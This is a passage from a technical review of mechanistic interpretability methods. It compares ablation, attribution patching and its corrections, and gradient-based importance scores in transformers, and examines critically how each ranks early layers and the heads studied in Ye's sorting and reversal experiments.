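and both of the last two terms can grow with the number of layers that follow. Nothing fixes which of them is larger, so ablation may overstate or understate the importance of an early layer.

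Some evidence points to repair in early layers. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, a layer's output partly opposes the output of the layer before it. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, and the pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of the network. When they removed a layer's output, the next layer wrote partly in the direction of the removed output, and this reversal was strongest in earlier layers. They caution that removing a layer's output puts the model in states that never occur in ordinary use.

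Other evidence points to disruption. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports that one transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, TabPFN(2.5), recovered from some skipped layers but typically not from skipped early ones. Rushing and Nanda informally observe that heads that attend to the previous token or continue a repeated sequence don't seem to have backups. They suggest that the model may always need these basic operations, an explanation that would also apply to much of what layer 0 does. *Phase Space Attention* (2026) acknowledges that its results include such disruption, because zeroing a feature in the first block also changed the inputs to every later layer.

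Removing components one at a time can exaggerate their importance even when the replacement value stays the same. *Accordion* (2026) studies a model that runs some of its layers a second time. Removing the second-pass updates of layers 7, 8 and 9 one at a time raised the loss by a total of 24.65 thousandths of a nat, while removing all three together raised it by 8.07 thousandths. The experiment doesn't identify why the separate effects add up to about three times the joint effect. In GPT-2 Small's name-completion circuit, the separate effects add up to less than the joint effect.

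These errors affect the comparison between layer 0 and the other layers. Belrose and colleagues found that only the first of Pythia 6.9B's blocks was crucial, but disruption may have raised the damage at layer 0 while self-repair lowered it in the middle layers. Removing layer 0 causes such a severe collapse that it could still be the most necessary block by a wide margin. However, its share of the total damage, such as the 62% that Abbes and colleagues report, doesn't measure its share of the computation.

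An experimenter can separate a late head's contribution from repair by later components by removing the head while freezing those components at their normal outputs. This doesn't work for layer 0 because nearly everything it contributes reaches the prediction through later layers, so freezing them would block its normal effect along with any repair.

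## Attribution patching and its errors

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every component tested. Attribution patching estimates the results of all those runs from one set of gradients. It multiplies the change in an activation between two prompts by the gradient at that activation. The resulting gradient score predicts the result of an intervention, so researchers can check it against real patching. It works well for many small components, but in early tests its errors were large for the residual stream and the first MLP.

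### A linear estimate of patching

In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda uses a pair of prompts. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the right answer is "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. The metric $M$ is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

Let $a$ be a component's activation on the corrupted prompt and $a+\delta$ its activation on the clean one. The effect of patching is $\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a)$. A Taylor expansion around $a$ gives

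$$\Delta = \nabla_a M\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta + \dots$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps the first term and drops the rest. A forward pass on each prompt supplies $\delta$ for every component, and one backward pass supplies every gradient. After that, each estimate takes only a multiplication and a sum.

Attribution patching saves a great deal of computation when the components are small. Patching every attention head at every position in GPT-2 XL, on a prompt of 100 tokens, would take 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass requires about as much computation as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four, and Nanda puts the speed-up at about 30,000 times. Patching single neurons would take even more passes. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024),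 in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

The method also works in the other direction, patching corrupted values into the clean run. If the replacement value is zero, then $\delta = -a$, and the estimate is the negative of gradient times activation.

Comparing two prompts that start with the same token removes one weakness of plain gradient norms, the effect of the gradient sink at the first token. In a decoder-only model, every activation before the changed word is the same on both prompts, so $\delta$ and the score are zero there, however large the gradient. At the changed word, layer 0 can still score highly simply because the new word enters the model there.

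### The first tests

Nanda compared the estimates with real patching in GPT-2 Small. The estimates were poor for the residual stream and the first MLP layer. They matched well for the outputs of all the other MLP layers and all the attention layers, and for the attention heads' outputs, queries, keys, values and attention patterns.

Normalisation made estimates for the residual stream inaccurate even close to the output, where Nanda had expected them to be near-perfect because little computation remains. Suppose the stream is (1, 0) in the corrupted run and (0, 1) in the clean run. The next step scales every vector to length 1, and the metric is the second coordinate minus the first. Patching raises the metric from −1 to 1, an increase of 2. The derivative of the scaling step ignores any change along the current vector, so the estimate leaves out the fall in the first coordinate and is only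 1.

Treating the normalisation factor as a constant in the backward pass gives the correct answer of 2, because the two vectors have the same length. Nanda suggests this change, and Kramár and colleagues think it would probably help with residual-stream patching, though they leave a proper test to later work. The normalisation problem affects small components less, because their output is usually almost at right angles to the rest of the stream, so the derivative ignores very little of it.

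Attribution patching probably fails at the first MLP for a different reason. Nanda points out that this layer works largely as an extended embedding in GPT-2 Small, and embeddings are discrete. The model receives one of about 50,000 tokens at each position, never a point halfway between "Mary" and "John", so the gradient at one name may poorly predict the effect of switching to the other.

These failures matter for layer 0 because a layer profile would normally score the first MLP and the stream that leaves the first block. Nanda tested one small model on one task and presented the results as scatter plots without error rates, so the size of the error in other models is an open question.

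Patching the whole residual stream at every position has the same true effect at any depth, so accurate whole-stream scores would be the same at every layer. If attribution patching gives a peak at layer 0, the peak comes entirely from the approximation, and this error can be detected without an experiment.

#### Scoring connections

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the formula to edges, the connections from one component's output to a later component's input. Their method, edge attribution patching, scores every edge and keeps the highest-scoring ones as the circuit for a task. They compared it with ACDC, which prunes edges by real patching, on three tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out by hand. Edge attribution patching recovered the known circuit best on two tasks, and ACDC did best on the third.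 Running ACDC on the edges that edge attribution patching had kept improved the results further.

This success didn't depend on accurate estimates. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimated and measured effects of edges had an $R^2$ of only 0.27. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which Syed and colleagues take to mean that attribution patching makes effects look twice as large as they are. But the slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads. The correlation is about 0.52, so the spreads are almost equal, and the low slope mainly reflects scatter. Attribution patching did overestimate a few of the highest-scoring edges, whose effects levelled off as the activation moved towards its corrupted value.

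A method can get many effect sizes wrong and still choose good edges, because it only needs to rank them well. The hand-made circuits are also an imperfect standard, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge.

Attribution patching can fail completely with some metrics. ACDC's developers recommended KL divergence, which measures how far the altered model's predictions have moved from the intact model's. The divergence is zero in the intact run and can't be negative, so it is at its minimum there and all its gradients are zero. Attribution patching with gradients from that run would give every component in every layer a score of zero.

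### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues wanted to find important components that attribution patching misses. False alarms matter less to them because they check the highest-scoring components by real patching afterwards, but a component with a wrongly low score never reaches that check. They found two common causes of such misses and corrected for them in a method called AtP\*.

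The first cause of error is saturated attention. If one key changes and everything else stays fixed, the attention weight on that position is an S-shaped function of its score, almost flat at both ends. Suppose a position's score exceeds the only other position's score by 10, which gives it a weight of 0.99995. If patching its key reduces that difference to 0, the weight falls to 0.5. The slope at the starting point is 0.000045, so the linear estimate is a fall of 0.00045, about 1,100 times too small.

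AtP\* recomputes the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key, and uses the gradient only from there on:

$$\hat\Delta = (A_{\text{patched}} - A)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial A}$$

Here $A$ is the set of attention weights. For all queries and keys together, this takes less computation than two more forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation, because self-repair often makes a component's indirect effect, through later layers, oppose its direct effect. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so real patching gives a total of 0.10. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is 11% too large in magnitude, the estimated total is almost exactly zero.

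The remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer's output each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. In a 12-layer model where a component's whole indirect effect passes through one layer, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, while the other estimates stay near zero. GradDrop divides their sum by 11 to allow for the component's own layer. The resulting average of 0.09 gives the component a chance of reaching the real patching stage.

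Kramár and colleagues looked at the three neurons in Pythia-12B that GradDrop helped most. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, compared with a median ratio of 0.77 among components with any direct effect. Cancellation between direct and indirect effects would produce such high ratios. The third neuron had no direct effect, so its low score must have had some other cause, perhaps two indirect routes that cancelled.

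To measure the gains, they counted the forward passes needed to find and verify the most important components in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Plain attribution patching needed fewer passes than all the alternatives they tried, including patching random groups of components. It remained effective, though somewhat less so, on a pair of unrelated text snippets. The corrections reduced the number of passes further, but the paper shows this mostly in plots and gives no single figure for the reduction.

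Recomputing the softmax produced most of the improvement for attention components on a prompt about countries. GradDrop is less clearly worth the extra computation. It needs about one backward pass per layer, or roughly half that with some reuse, and it helps less when scores are averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. Kramár and colleagues recommend both corrections for a single pair of prompts. For many pairs, they recommend only the softmax correction for attention components and plain attribution patching for MLP neurons.

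They are less confident about whole layers, where the changes are larger and less linear, and suggest that ordinary patching may be better. This is good advice for a layer profile. A 32-layer model has only 32 blocks to patch, so the gradient method saves little computation on a short list of prompts, and it adds errors that could be largest at layer 0.

### When two attention scores carry the same information

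Sometimes the gradient is small and real patching of one component also shows almost no effect. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) describes a kind of self-repair within a single attention head. Suppose a head gives three positions scores of 10, 10 and 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0. The softmax turns the scores into weights of about 0.49999, 0.49999 and 0.00002, and the output is the weighted sum of the values.

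| Scores | Output | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 0 (intact) | 0.99998 | – |
| 0, 10, 0 | 0.99995 | 0.00002 |
| 10, 0, 0 | 0.99995 | 0.00002 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.66667 | 0.33331 |

Removing one of the high scores moves nearly all its weight to the other, which has the same value. Removing both spreads the weight evenly over the three positions, and the output falls by a third.

The gradient is just as misleading. With weights $s_j$, values $v_j$ and output $o$, the derivative with respect to score $j$ is

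$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial a_j} = s_j\,(v_j - o)$$

For either high score this is 0.5 × 0.00002, or about 0.00001. Multiplying by the change of 10 gives an estimated effect of 0.0001. The softmax correction in AtP\* doesn't help, because it recovers the effect of changing one score, which is only 0.00002.

Edin and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. Removing a head's two largest attention scores together often had a bigger effect than the sum of the two separate removals. Their method, gradient interaction modifications (GIM), leaves the forward pass alone and makes three changes to the backward pass:

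- It recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which spreads the attention weights more evenly and makes exact cancellation less likely.
- It treats the normalisation factor as a constant, as Nanda had suggested.
- It halves the gradient wherever two varying quantities multiply each other. Without this, gradient times activation would credit each factor of $xy$ with the full $xy$, counting the product twice.

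In the example, the temperature they used, 2, raises the gradient roughly a hundredfold, to about 0.001. Each high score then gets about 0.01. An equal split of the joint effect would give each 0.17, so the correction moves the estimates in the right direction but is much too small here.

The results on real models are stronger. Edin and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on six datasets. In one test, they removed the highest-scoring words in turn and measured how far the model's output fell on average. For Llama-3.2 1B on yes-or-no reading questions, the average fall was 18% with gradient times input, 20% with integrated gradients and 69% with GIM. GIM had the best scores for most combinations of model and dataset, although AttnLRP, an earlier set of modified backpropagation rules, beat it on several.

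They also tested the scores inside the models, one layer at a time. GIM did clearly better than attribution patching, integrated gradients and the softmax part of AtP\* in the early layers, while integrated gradients did slightly better in the middle and late layers. This is encouraging for work on early layers, but each test compares parts within a single layer, so it doesn't validate a ranking of layer 0 against layer 20. Edin and colleagues also say they can't be sure the higher temperature works because it corrects for self-repair. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, the temperature change sometimes made the scores worse.

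### Errors that arise in later layers

The term that attribution patching drops, $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$, depends on the curvature of the rest of the network. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that this curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the patched component, and the two had almost no correlation (0.04). They conclude that corrections such as those in AtP\* and GIM are incomplete because they fix only particular steps.

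A second backward pass can calculate the missing term without building the full matrix $H$. This correction can be made in one step, or in several smaller steps from one activation to the other, with a recalculation at each step. Zhang and Wang tested both versions against real patching on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. "Names" means completing a sentence with the right name, and "facts" means factual recall.

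| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |

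On the name task, taking several steps nearly always brings the estimate close to real patching. A single step can overshoot badly when the two activations are far apart, as in Pythia-410M. Integrated gradients performs about as well as the five-step correction, but running it separately for each head would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task on the largest models.

The errors on factual recall are harder to explain by curvature. By completeness, integrated gradients along the line between the two activations must converge to the true effect of the patch as the number of steps grows. With ten steps, the error in Pythia-410M was still 64%. On the name task in the same model, using 35 steps instead of ten seems not to have reduced the error. Perhaps the estimates and the real patching didn't measure exactly the same change.

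The one-step correction can substantially improve the estimate for an individual component. In GPT-2 Small, a layer 4 head that detects repeated names ranked 7th among all heads by real patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it up to 12th. In Pythia-410M, the relative size of the missing term was greatest for heads in layers 11 to 15, where the model does most of its computation for the name task. This fits Nanda's finding that attribution patching's errors are not largest for heads in the first layers, although neither result covers the first MLP in larger models.

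GIM did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of Zhang and Wang's 13 comparisons. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, its error was 54.7%, three times that of plain attribution patching. Part of this gap comes from the test, which treats the effect of patching one component at a time as the correct answer. In the example with two equal attention scores, a method that gave each score its fair share of the joint effect would be rated very inaccurate. Plain attribution patching is the better choice for predicting the effect of patching one head, but these results don't show which method better identifies components that back each other up.

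### How gradient methods rank on a shared benchmark

Gradient methods do best when the goal is to find a small set of connections that reproduces a behaviour. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tests methods for finding such sets on name completion, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The main models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

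Each method ranks the connections in a model. The benchmark keeps only the top-ranked share, gives all other connections the values they would have on a different prompt, and calculates the circuit's faithfulness:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference between two answers, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every connection replaced. A value of 1 means the circuit has the same logit difference as the full model. Mueller and colleagues repeat this measurement for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, so that a method's result doesn't depend on a single choice of size. They report two overall scores, one for how well the circuits perform the task and one for how closely they match the full model, including the parts that make its answers worse.

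Attribution methods performed best, along with methods that train a mask to decide which connections to keep. This result is unlikely to be an artefact of hand-made circuits, because the test runs the selected circuit and measures what it does.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a variant of edge attribution patching by Hanna and colleagues that uses integrated gradients to make the resulting circuits more faithful. This variant handles all the connections at once, whereas the head-by-head version of integrated gradients required too much computation for Zhang and Wang's largest models.

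Entrants in a later competition on the same benchmark improved on single methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports two particularly effective approaches, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions to the behaviour.

A high place on this benchmark is good evidence that a method can sort thousands of connections into a useful order. But a method could rank nearly all of them well and still misjudge the total effect of a single large component, such as the first MLP.

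## Gradients against ablation in models that reverse and sort numbers

Ye trained small transformers to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Each model had only 20 components, so Ye could ablate every one and check the whole gradient ranking. The gradient ranking agreed fairly well with ablation on reversal but poorly on sorting, where it ranked many early heads too high and many late heads too low. Ye concludes that gradients systematically overvalue early layers. The results support a narrower conclusion, because the gradient peak was in layer 1, not layer 0, and the early heads that seemed overrated mattered a great deal when Ye removed them together.

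### Twenty components, ranked twice

Each model has four layers, and each layer has four attention heads and an MLP. The models trained on lists of 3 to 7 integers between 1 and 99. Ye then tested them on lists of 8 to 11 integers and counted an answer as correct only if every number was right. For each model, Ye looked for a list length at which accuracy was between 20% and 75%, so that an ablation could lower accuracy and its effect would be large enough to see. The analysis includes ten sorting models and nine reversal models, each with a different random seed, and excludes a tenth reversal model because its accuracy never reached that range.

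The gradient score is the norm of the weight gradient, adjusted for size and averaged over 50 batches of the longer lists. For attention heads, it excludes the query and key matrices, which determine where a head attends, and uses the matrices that determine what it writes. The ablation score is the drop in accuracy under mean or zero ablation. Ye compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones.

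| Task | Mean ablation | Zero ablation | Range over seeds (mean ablation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.59 to 0.82 |
| Sorting | 0.27 | 0.34 | −0.18 to 0.64 |

The two replacement values give nearly the same result, so the choice between them doesn't explain the gap between the tasks.

On sorting, gradients predict ablation results only weakly. The average correlation over all ten sorting models is 0.27, about three standard errors above zero. Ye describes the gradient ranking in the model with a correlation of −0.18 as "actively inversely predictive" of importance. That is too strong, because correlations between unrelated rankings of 20 items have a standard deviation of about 0.23, so chance alone could easily produce −0.18. The best evidence for a reversal is a preliminary check with activation patching, which gave −0.445 in a single model, right at the conventional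 threshold for significance.

Noise in the ablation ranking may also lower the correlation. The starting accuracies and joint drops that Ye lists for sorting are all whole percentages, as they would be on a test of 100 lists. If the test was that small, a three-point drop from removing a head means a net loss of three correctly sorted lists. The order of such heads would then be largely luck, which no score could predict.

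The two scores also depend on different lists. The gradient of the loss with respect to the right number's logit is −0.01 when the model gives that number a probability of 0.99, and −0.99 when the probability is 0.01. Lists that the model gets wrong therefore contribute most of the gradient, whereas ablation can lower accuracy only on lists that the model previously got right. This applies to both tasks, so it can't explain why sorting came out worse, but computing the gradient only on correctly solved lists would have made the comparison fairer.

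### Why the overrated heads gather in layer 1

Ye ranked the components from 1 (lowest) to 20 (highest) on each score and subtracted the ablation rank from the gradient rank. A component is a "Gradient Bloat" if the difference is 6 or more, which means its gradient overrates it, and a "Hidden Hero" if the difference is −6 or less, which means its gradient underrates it. The table gives each layer's average gradient norm and number of heads of each kind on sorting. The head counts are summed over ten models, so each layer has 40 heads in total.

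| Layer | Gradient norm | Underrated heads | Overrated heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.139 | 6 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.172 | 1 | 21 |
| 2 | 0.093 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.052 | 17 | 0 |

Taken at face value, the gradient profile would suggest that layer 1 dominates, since its norm is about 24% higher than layer 0's. Ye's main text describes the norms as falling steadily with depth, but an appendix correctly says that they fall after layer 1. The model is so shallow that layer 1 ends at the halfway point, so "early layers" is an imprecise description of where the problem is.

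Layer 0 has 10 overrated heads and 6 underrated ones, which are unremarkable numbers. If the gradient and ablation rankings were unrelated, a head would have about a 26% chance of being overrated and the same chance of being underrated, so each layer would have 10.5 of each on average. The head counts leave out the MLPs. Ye's layer profile doesn't cover them either, although the MLP was the most fragile part of layer 0 in deletion experiments on GPT-2 Small.

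Ye found the concentration in layers 1 and 3 at stricter and looser thresholds too, but it doesn't require late heads to be especially important. If layer 1's heads always had the four highest gradient ranks, layer 3's always had the four lowest, and ablation ranks were random, one would expect 25 overrated heads in layer 1 and 25 underrated heads in layer 3. Ye found 21 and 17. Gradients that decrease with depth, combined with ablation effects that don't follow the same trend, are enough to produce the pattern.

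The labels are stronger than the definition justifies. Ye defines Hidden Heroes as causally essential, but a component with gradient rank 1 and ablation rank 7 qualifies even though 13 of the 20 components matter more. Similarly, the seventh most important component counts as a Bloat if its gradient is the largest.

Ye attributes the slope partly to architecture, since gradients tend to be larger early in the network whatever the components do. Ye also hypothesizes that early layers learn broad features while late layers carry out the comparisons that sorting needs, which would take measurements during training to test. Gradients from an untrained copy of each model would have shown how much of the slope is architectural, but Ye doesn't report any.

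The reversal models also have gradients that fall with depth, yet their gradient ranking matches ablation much better than the sorting models' ranking does. The fall alone therefore doesn't explain why gradients disagree with ablation on sorting. Plausibly, reversal relies more on early components than sorting does, so a ranking that favours them is mostly right. In that case, the 0.72 may be partly a coincidence, because the gradients happen to be largest in the components that reversal needs, and it shouldn't be taken as evidence that gradients find important components on easy problems.

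Ye also takes the recurrence of particular heads across seeds as a sign of real functional roles. Head 3 in layer 3 was underrated in seven of the ten sorting models, and heads 1 and 3 in layer 1 were overrated in six. But head numbers are arbitrary. Swapping two heads and their weights within a layer leaves the model's output unchanged, and random initialisation doesn't favour either one. With 17 underrated heads spread over four positions in layer 3, each position would average about four seeds, and at least one would reach seven by chance about a quarter of the time. Six seeds for two heads in layer 1 is even less surprising, since the average there is already above five.

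Attention patterns are a better clue to what the heads do. In the model with the −0.18 correlation, two underrated heads in layer 3 attended to specific positions, while two overrated heads in layer 1 spread their attention widely or directed it to a sink token. A head that always reads the same token writes nearly the same vector every time, so mean ablation would hardly change its output. Sinks can also enlarge the gradient at the value vectors, which could raise such a head's score. Four heads in one model are too few to confirm this explanation, but it is easy to test in the other models.

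### Removing heads together

Ye removed the two most extreme misranked components of each kind to measure how much they affected accuracy. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, with the standard deviation across models.

| Task | Two underrated components removed | Two overrated components removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 36.4 ± 22.8 | 10.1 ± 10.4 |
| Sorting | 13.9 ± 9.4 | 25.4 ± 23.2 |

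On reversal, removing the underrated pair did more damage, as Ye's labels would suggest. On sorting, where gradients are supposed to mislead, removing the overrated, high-gradient pair did more damage on average, by 11.5 points. That difference is only about one and a half standard errors, so it may not hold up, but it gives no reason to think that the overrated heads are dispensable. The abstract pairs the poor correlation on sorting with the 36.4-point loss from removing Hidden Heroes, but that loss comes from reversal, where gradients did well.

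Ye recognises the problem and attributes it to redundancy. Removing overrated components one at a time from the sorting models lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while removing all of a model's overrated components together lowered it by 43.8. In one model, single removals slightly improved accuracy on average, but removing the components together reduced it from 73% to zero.

Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that ratio divides the 43.8-point drop from removing a whole group by the 3.1-point average drop from removing one member. If the components had independent effects, the joint drop should equal the sum of the individual drops. The sorting models had 35 overrated heads in total, or 3.5 per model, so the sum would be about 11 points and the ratio about 4. Any overrated MLPs in the groups would lower the ratio further. Removing two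 components gives a similar ratio: the drop of 25.4 points is about four times the 6.2 points expected from two average members.

A fourfold excess is still a large effect, but it doesn't occur in every model. In one model, removing a single component caused an average drop of 9 points, and removing the whole group caused a drop of 14. The group must have contained at least two components, since the two figures would otherwise be equal. The individual drops therefore added up to at least 18 points, more than the joint drop.

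The joint drop in accuracy can also exceed the sum of the individual drops when no heads are redundant. Suppose the right number leads its nearest rival by 3 logits, and each of four heads contributes 1 to that lead. Removing one head reduces the lead to 2, so the answer stays correct. Removing all four reduces it to −1, so the answer is wrong. Ye's results can't distinguish this case, where the heads' contributions simply add up, from a circuit whose heads compensate for one another. Measuring the logit lead would, because when contributions add up, the joint effect on the lead is the sum of the separate effects.

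The gradient correctly indicated that these heads matter as a group, although removing them one at a time did not show this. Ye's paper describes them as having a "negligible functional impact" in the abstract but as "collectively critical" in the conclusion. The joint removals support the second description. Deleting these heads as bloat would eliminate most of the model's accuracy.

Other groups of heads behave in the opposite way. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports group ablations of induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before. Removing the five strongest induction heads in each model eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of the model's improvement on repeated text. The smallest losses, 3.6% in GPT-2 Large and 4.7% in GPT-2 Medium, suggest that other heads can perform the same function. But in four models, the damage from removing the five heads plus the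 damage from removing only the rest of their wider group was well over the damage from removing the whole group at once. This is expected when heads depend on each other. If head B needs something that head A supplies, removing either one disrupts the computation, and removing the other as well does little further damage.

That study also shows the value of a random control. In GPT-Neo, removing randomly chosen heads from the same layers eliminated as much as 97.1% of the improvement, so the paper doesn't count its GPT-Neo result as evidence. Ye compares overrated components with underrated ones but not with random sets of the same size. Without that comparison, it's hard to know how much of the 43.8 points is specific to the overrated group and how much would result from removing any three or four components from a 20-component model.

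### The score that Ye tested

Ye presents the experiment as a test of the gradient methods behind pruning (deleting parts of a network to make it smaller) and circuit discovery. Most of those methods use a different score. Ye cites work by Michel and colleagues from 2019 as an example of pruning by gradient magnitude. As *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) describes it, their score puts an imaginary volume control $\xi_h$ on each head, set to 1, and takes the derivative of the loss with respect to it. If the head's output is $u_h$, the chain rule gives

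$$\left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h}\right|_{\xi_h=1} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial u_h}\cdot u_h$$

The first example uses gradient times activation, which directly estimates the effect of removing the head. The second, by Han and colleagues in 2015, prunes weights by their size. The third, ACDC, which Ye cites for circuit discovery, uses real patching. So the experiment doesn't test any of the three.

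The comparison tests whether the norm of a weight gradient predicts the effect of an ablation, which the mathematics gave little reason to expect. Calculating gradient times activation for the same 20 components would take little extra computation, and it would show how much of the failure on sorting comes from gradients in general rather than from the norm of the weight gradient.

It is also unclear whether small models are the easiest case for gradients, although Ye argues that they are. The tasks are simple, but the model has only sixteen heads, so removing one is a large change. Gradients give linear estimates, which are more accurate for small changes.

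### Multiplying gradients by weights

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, put the size of the weight back into the score. For a single weight $\theta_i$ and loss $\ell$,

$$\mathrm{WAG}_i = -\theta_i\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_i}$$

The score $\mathrm{WAG}_i$ measures how sensitive the loss is to a proportional change in weight $i$. Raising each weight $i$ by a small fraction $\epsilon_i$ changes the loss by about $-\sum_i \epsilon_i \mathrm{WAG}_i$. The score is also the linear estimate of how much the loss would rise if weight $i$ were set to zero.

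Datta and colleagues ranked the weights in the attention and MLP matrices of LLaMA3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B, set the top-ranked ones to zero, and tested the models on programming, maths and commonsense questions. In LLaMA3.2-3B, removing about 1,500 weights, or one in two million, brought scores close to zero on most tests. With 8,000 weights removed, Qwen3-4B answered a simple sharing problem by repeating the name "Greg". It still answered correctly when the same number of weights were chosen by gradient alone or by size alone.

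The design of the comparison somewhat favours the product. Setting a weight to zero moves it by its own size, so deleting a tiny weight changes almost nothing, even if its gradient is large. The gradient may accurately measure how sensitive the model is to that weight, but it alone can't predict the effect of a deletion, which also depends on the weight's size. The same limit applies to Ye's score.

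The product is much better at finding sensitive weights than at predicting the effect of deleting them. For the weights with the most negative scores, the linear estimate predicts that deletion will lower the loss, but deleting them also wrecked the models. The theory covers small proportional changes, whereas deletion changes a weight by 100%, and here thousands of weights were deleted at once. A large score of either sign is therefore a reason to leave a weight alone, but the sign does not show whether deleting the weight would improve the model.

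It was already known that a few weights can have this much influence, although Datta and colleagues call the collapse a novel failure mode. Apple's *The Super Weight* describes cases in which a single parameter has a disproportionate effect on a language model. Datta and colleagues add a new, simple way of ranking such weights, but they don't compare it with Apple's.

The same scores rank the layers differently depending on whether one looks at the most extreme scores or their average size, and neither method singles out layer 0. The weights with the most extreme scores were mostly in the last layers. In Gemma3-12B, the final layer alone had up to 6,665 of the roughly 24,000 weights selected. But the average size of the scores was highest in early layers for the commonsense questions and near the middle for maths and programming.

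A third summary keeps the signs of the scores. Datta and colleagues found that positive and negative scores nearly cancelled in every layer, leaving an average close to zero. The sum of a layer's signed scores is the linear estimate of the damage from zeroing all its weights. If the positive and negative totals are as balanced as the averages suggest, that estimate is small for every layer, including any whose removal would ruin the model. So multiplying by the weights improves the choice of individual parameters but doesn't give a usable estimate for a whole layer.

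They also used the score to choose which MLP layer to change when teaching a model a new fact, and compared this with a choice based on causal mediation, a form of patching. In LLaMA3.2-3B, the two choices had overall scores within about 0.01 of each other on four datasets. In Gemma3-12B, choosing by the weight-adjusted score did better by 0.059 and 0.045 on two of them. This is useful for editing, but the best layer for writing in a new fact may not be where the model looks up the old one, and the best layer to tune may not be the one that drives the output.

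### Looking for the pattern in pretrained models

Ye leaves open whether the pattern appears in pretrained models such as GPT-2 or LLaMA, and there seems to be no direct replication. The closest result is from Abbes and colleagues, who found an average correlation of +0.47 for whole layers. That lies between Ye's results for sorting and reversal, but it doesn't show whether early heads are overrated.

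Some work on pretrained models is more favourable to gradients. *Reversed Attention* (2024) ranks heads by the size of an attention-like map computed in the backward pass. It tests the ranking by switching off every head in GPT2-xl or Llama2-7B, then switching them back on in ranked order to see how quickly performance returns. The paper compares this order with one from causal mediation and concludes that the backward-pass map reflects each head's importance. Both the score and the test differ from Ye's. Switching heads on one after another measures what each head adds to those already on, so a group of heads can appear important even if each would look unimportant when removed alone.

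*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) comes closer to Ye's design. It correlates accumulated gradients with changes in translation accuracy in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Gemma 3 1B and EuroLLM 9B. But the intervention forces a head to give 99% of its attention to a chosen word. This measures what the head could contribute if it attended there. A head can have a large effect in that test while contributing little in normal use.

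A proper replication would also need a reliable ablation. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes an easy mistake in GPT-2 Small, which is to switch off a head by zeroing what seems to be its share of the attention module's output. The module has already mixed the heads together by then, so the zeroed numbers don't belong to any one head. On a copying task, the effects measured this way had a correlation of 0.057 with those from a corrected version that ablates heads before the mixing, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. A gradient ranking that agrees with the corrected ablation could therefore look useless when compared with the faulty one.

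The corrected ablation gave stable results when scored by log-probability instead of accuracy. The rankings of all 144 heads on two separate sets of examples correlated at 0.974, and removing the top five heads did more damage on new examples than removing almost any of 1,000 random sets, including sets matched by layer. The same methods would suit Ye's question. An experimenter could rank GPT-2 Small's heads by weight gradient and by gradient times activation, compare both rankings with the corrected ablation, and remove the most overrated heads singly and together. If gradient times activation also overrated the early heads, the problem would extend beyond the weight-gradient norm.

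## Tests that saliency maps over inputs have failed

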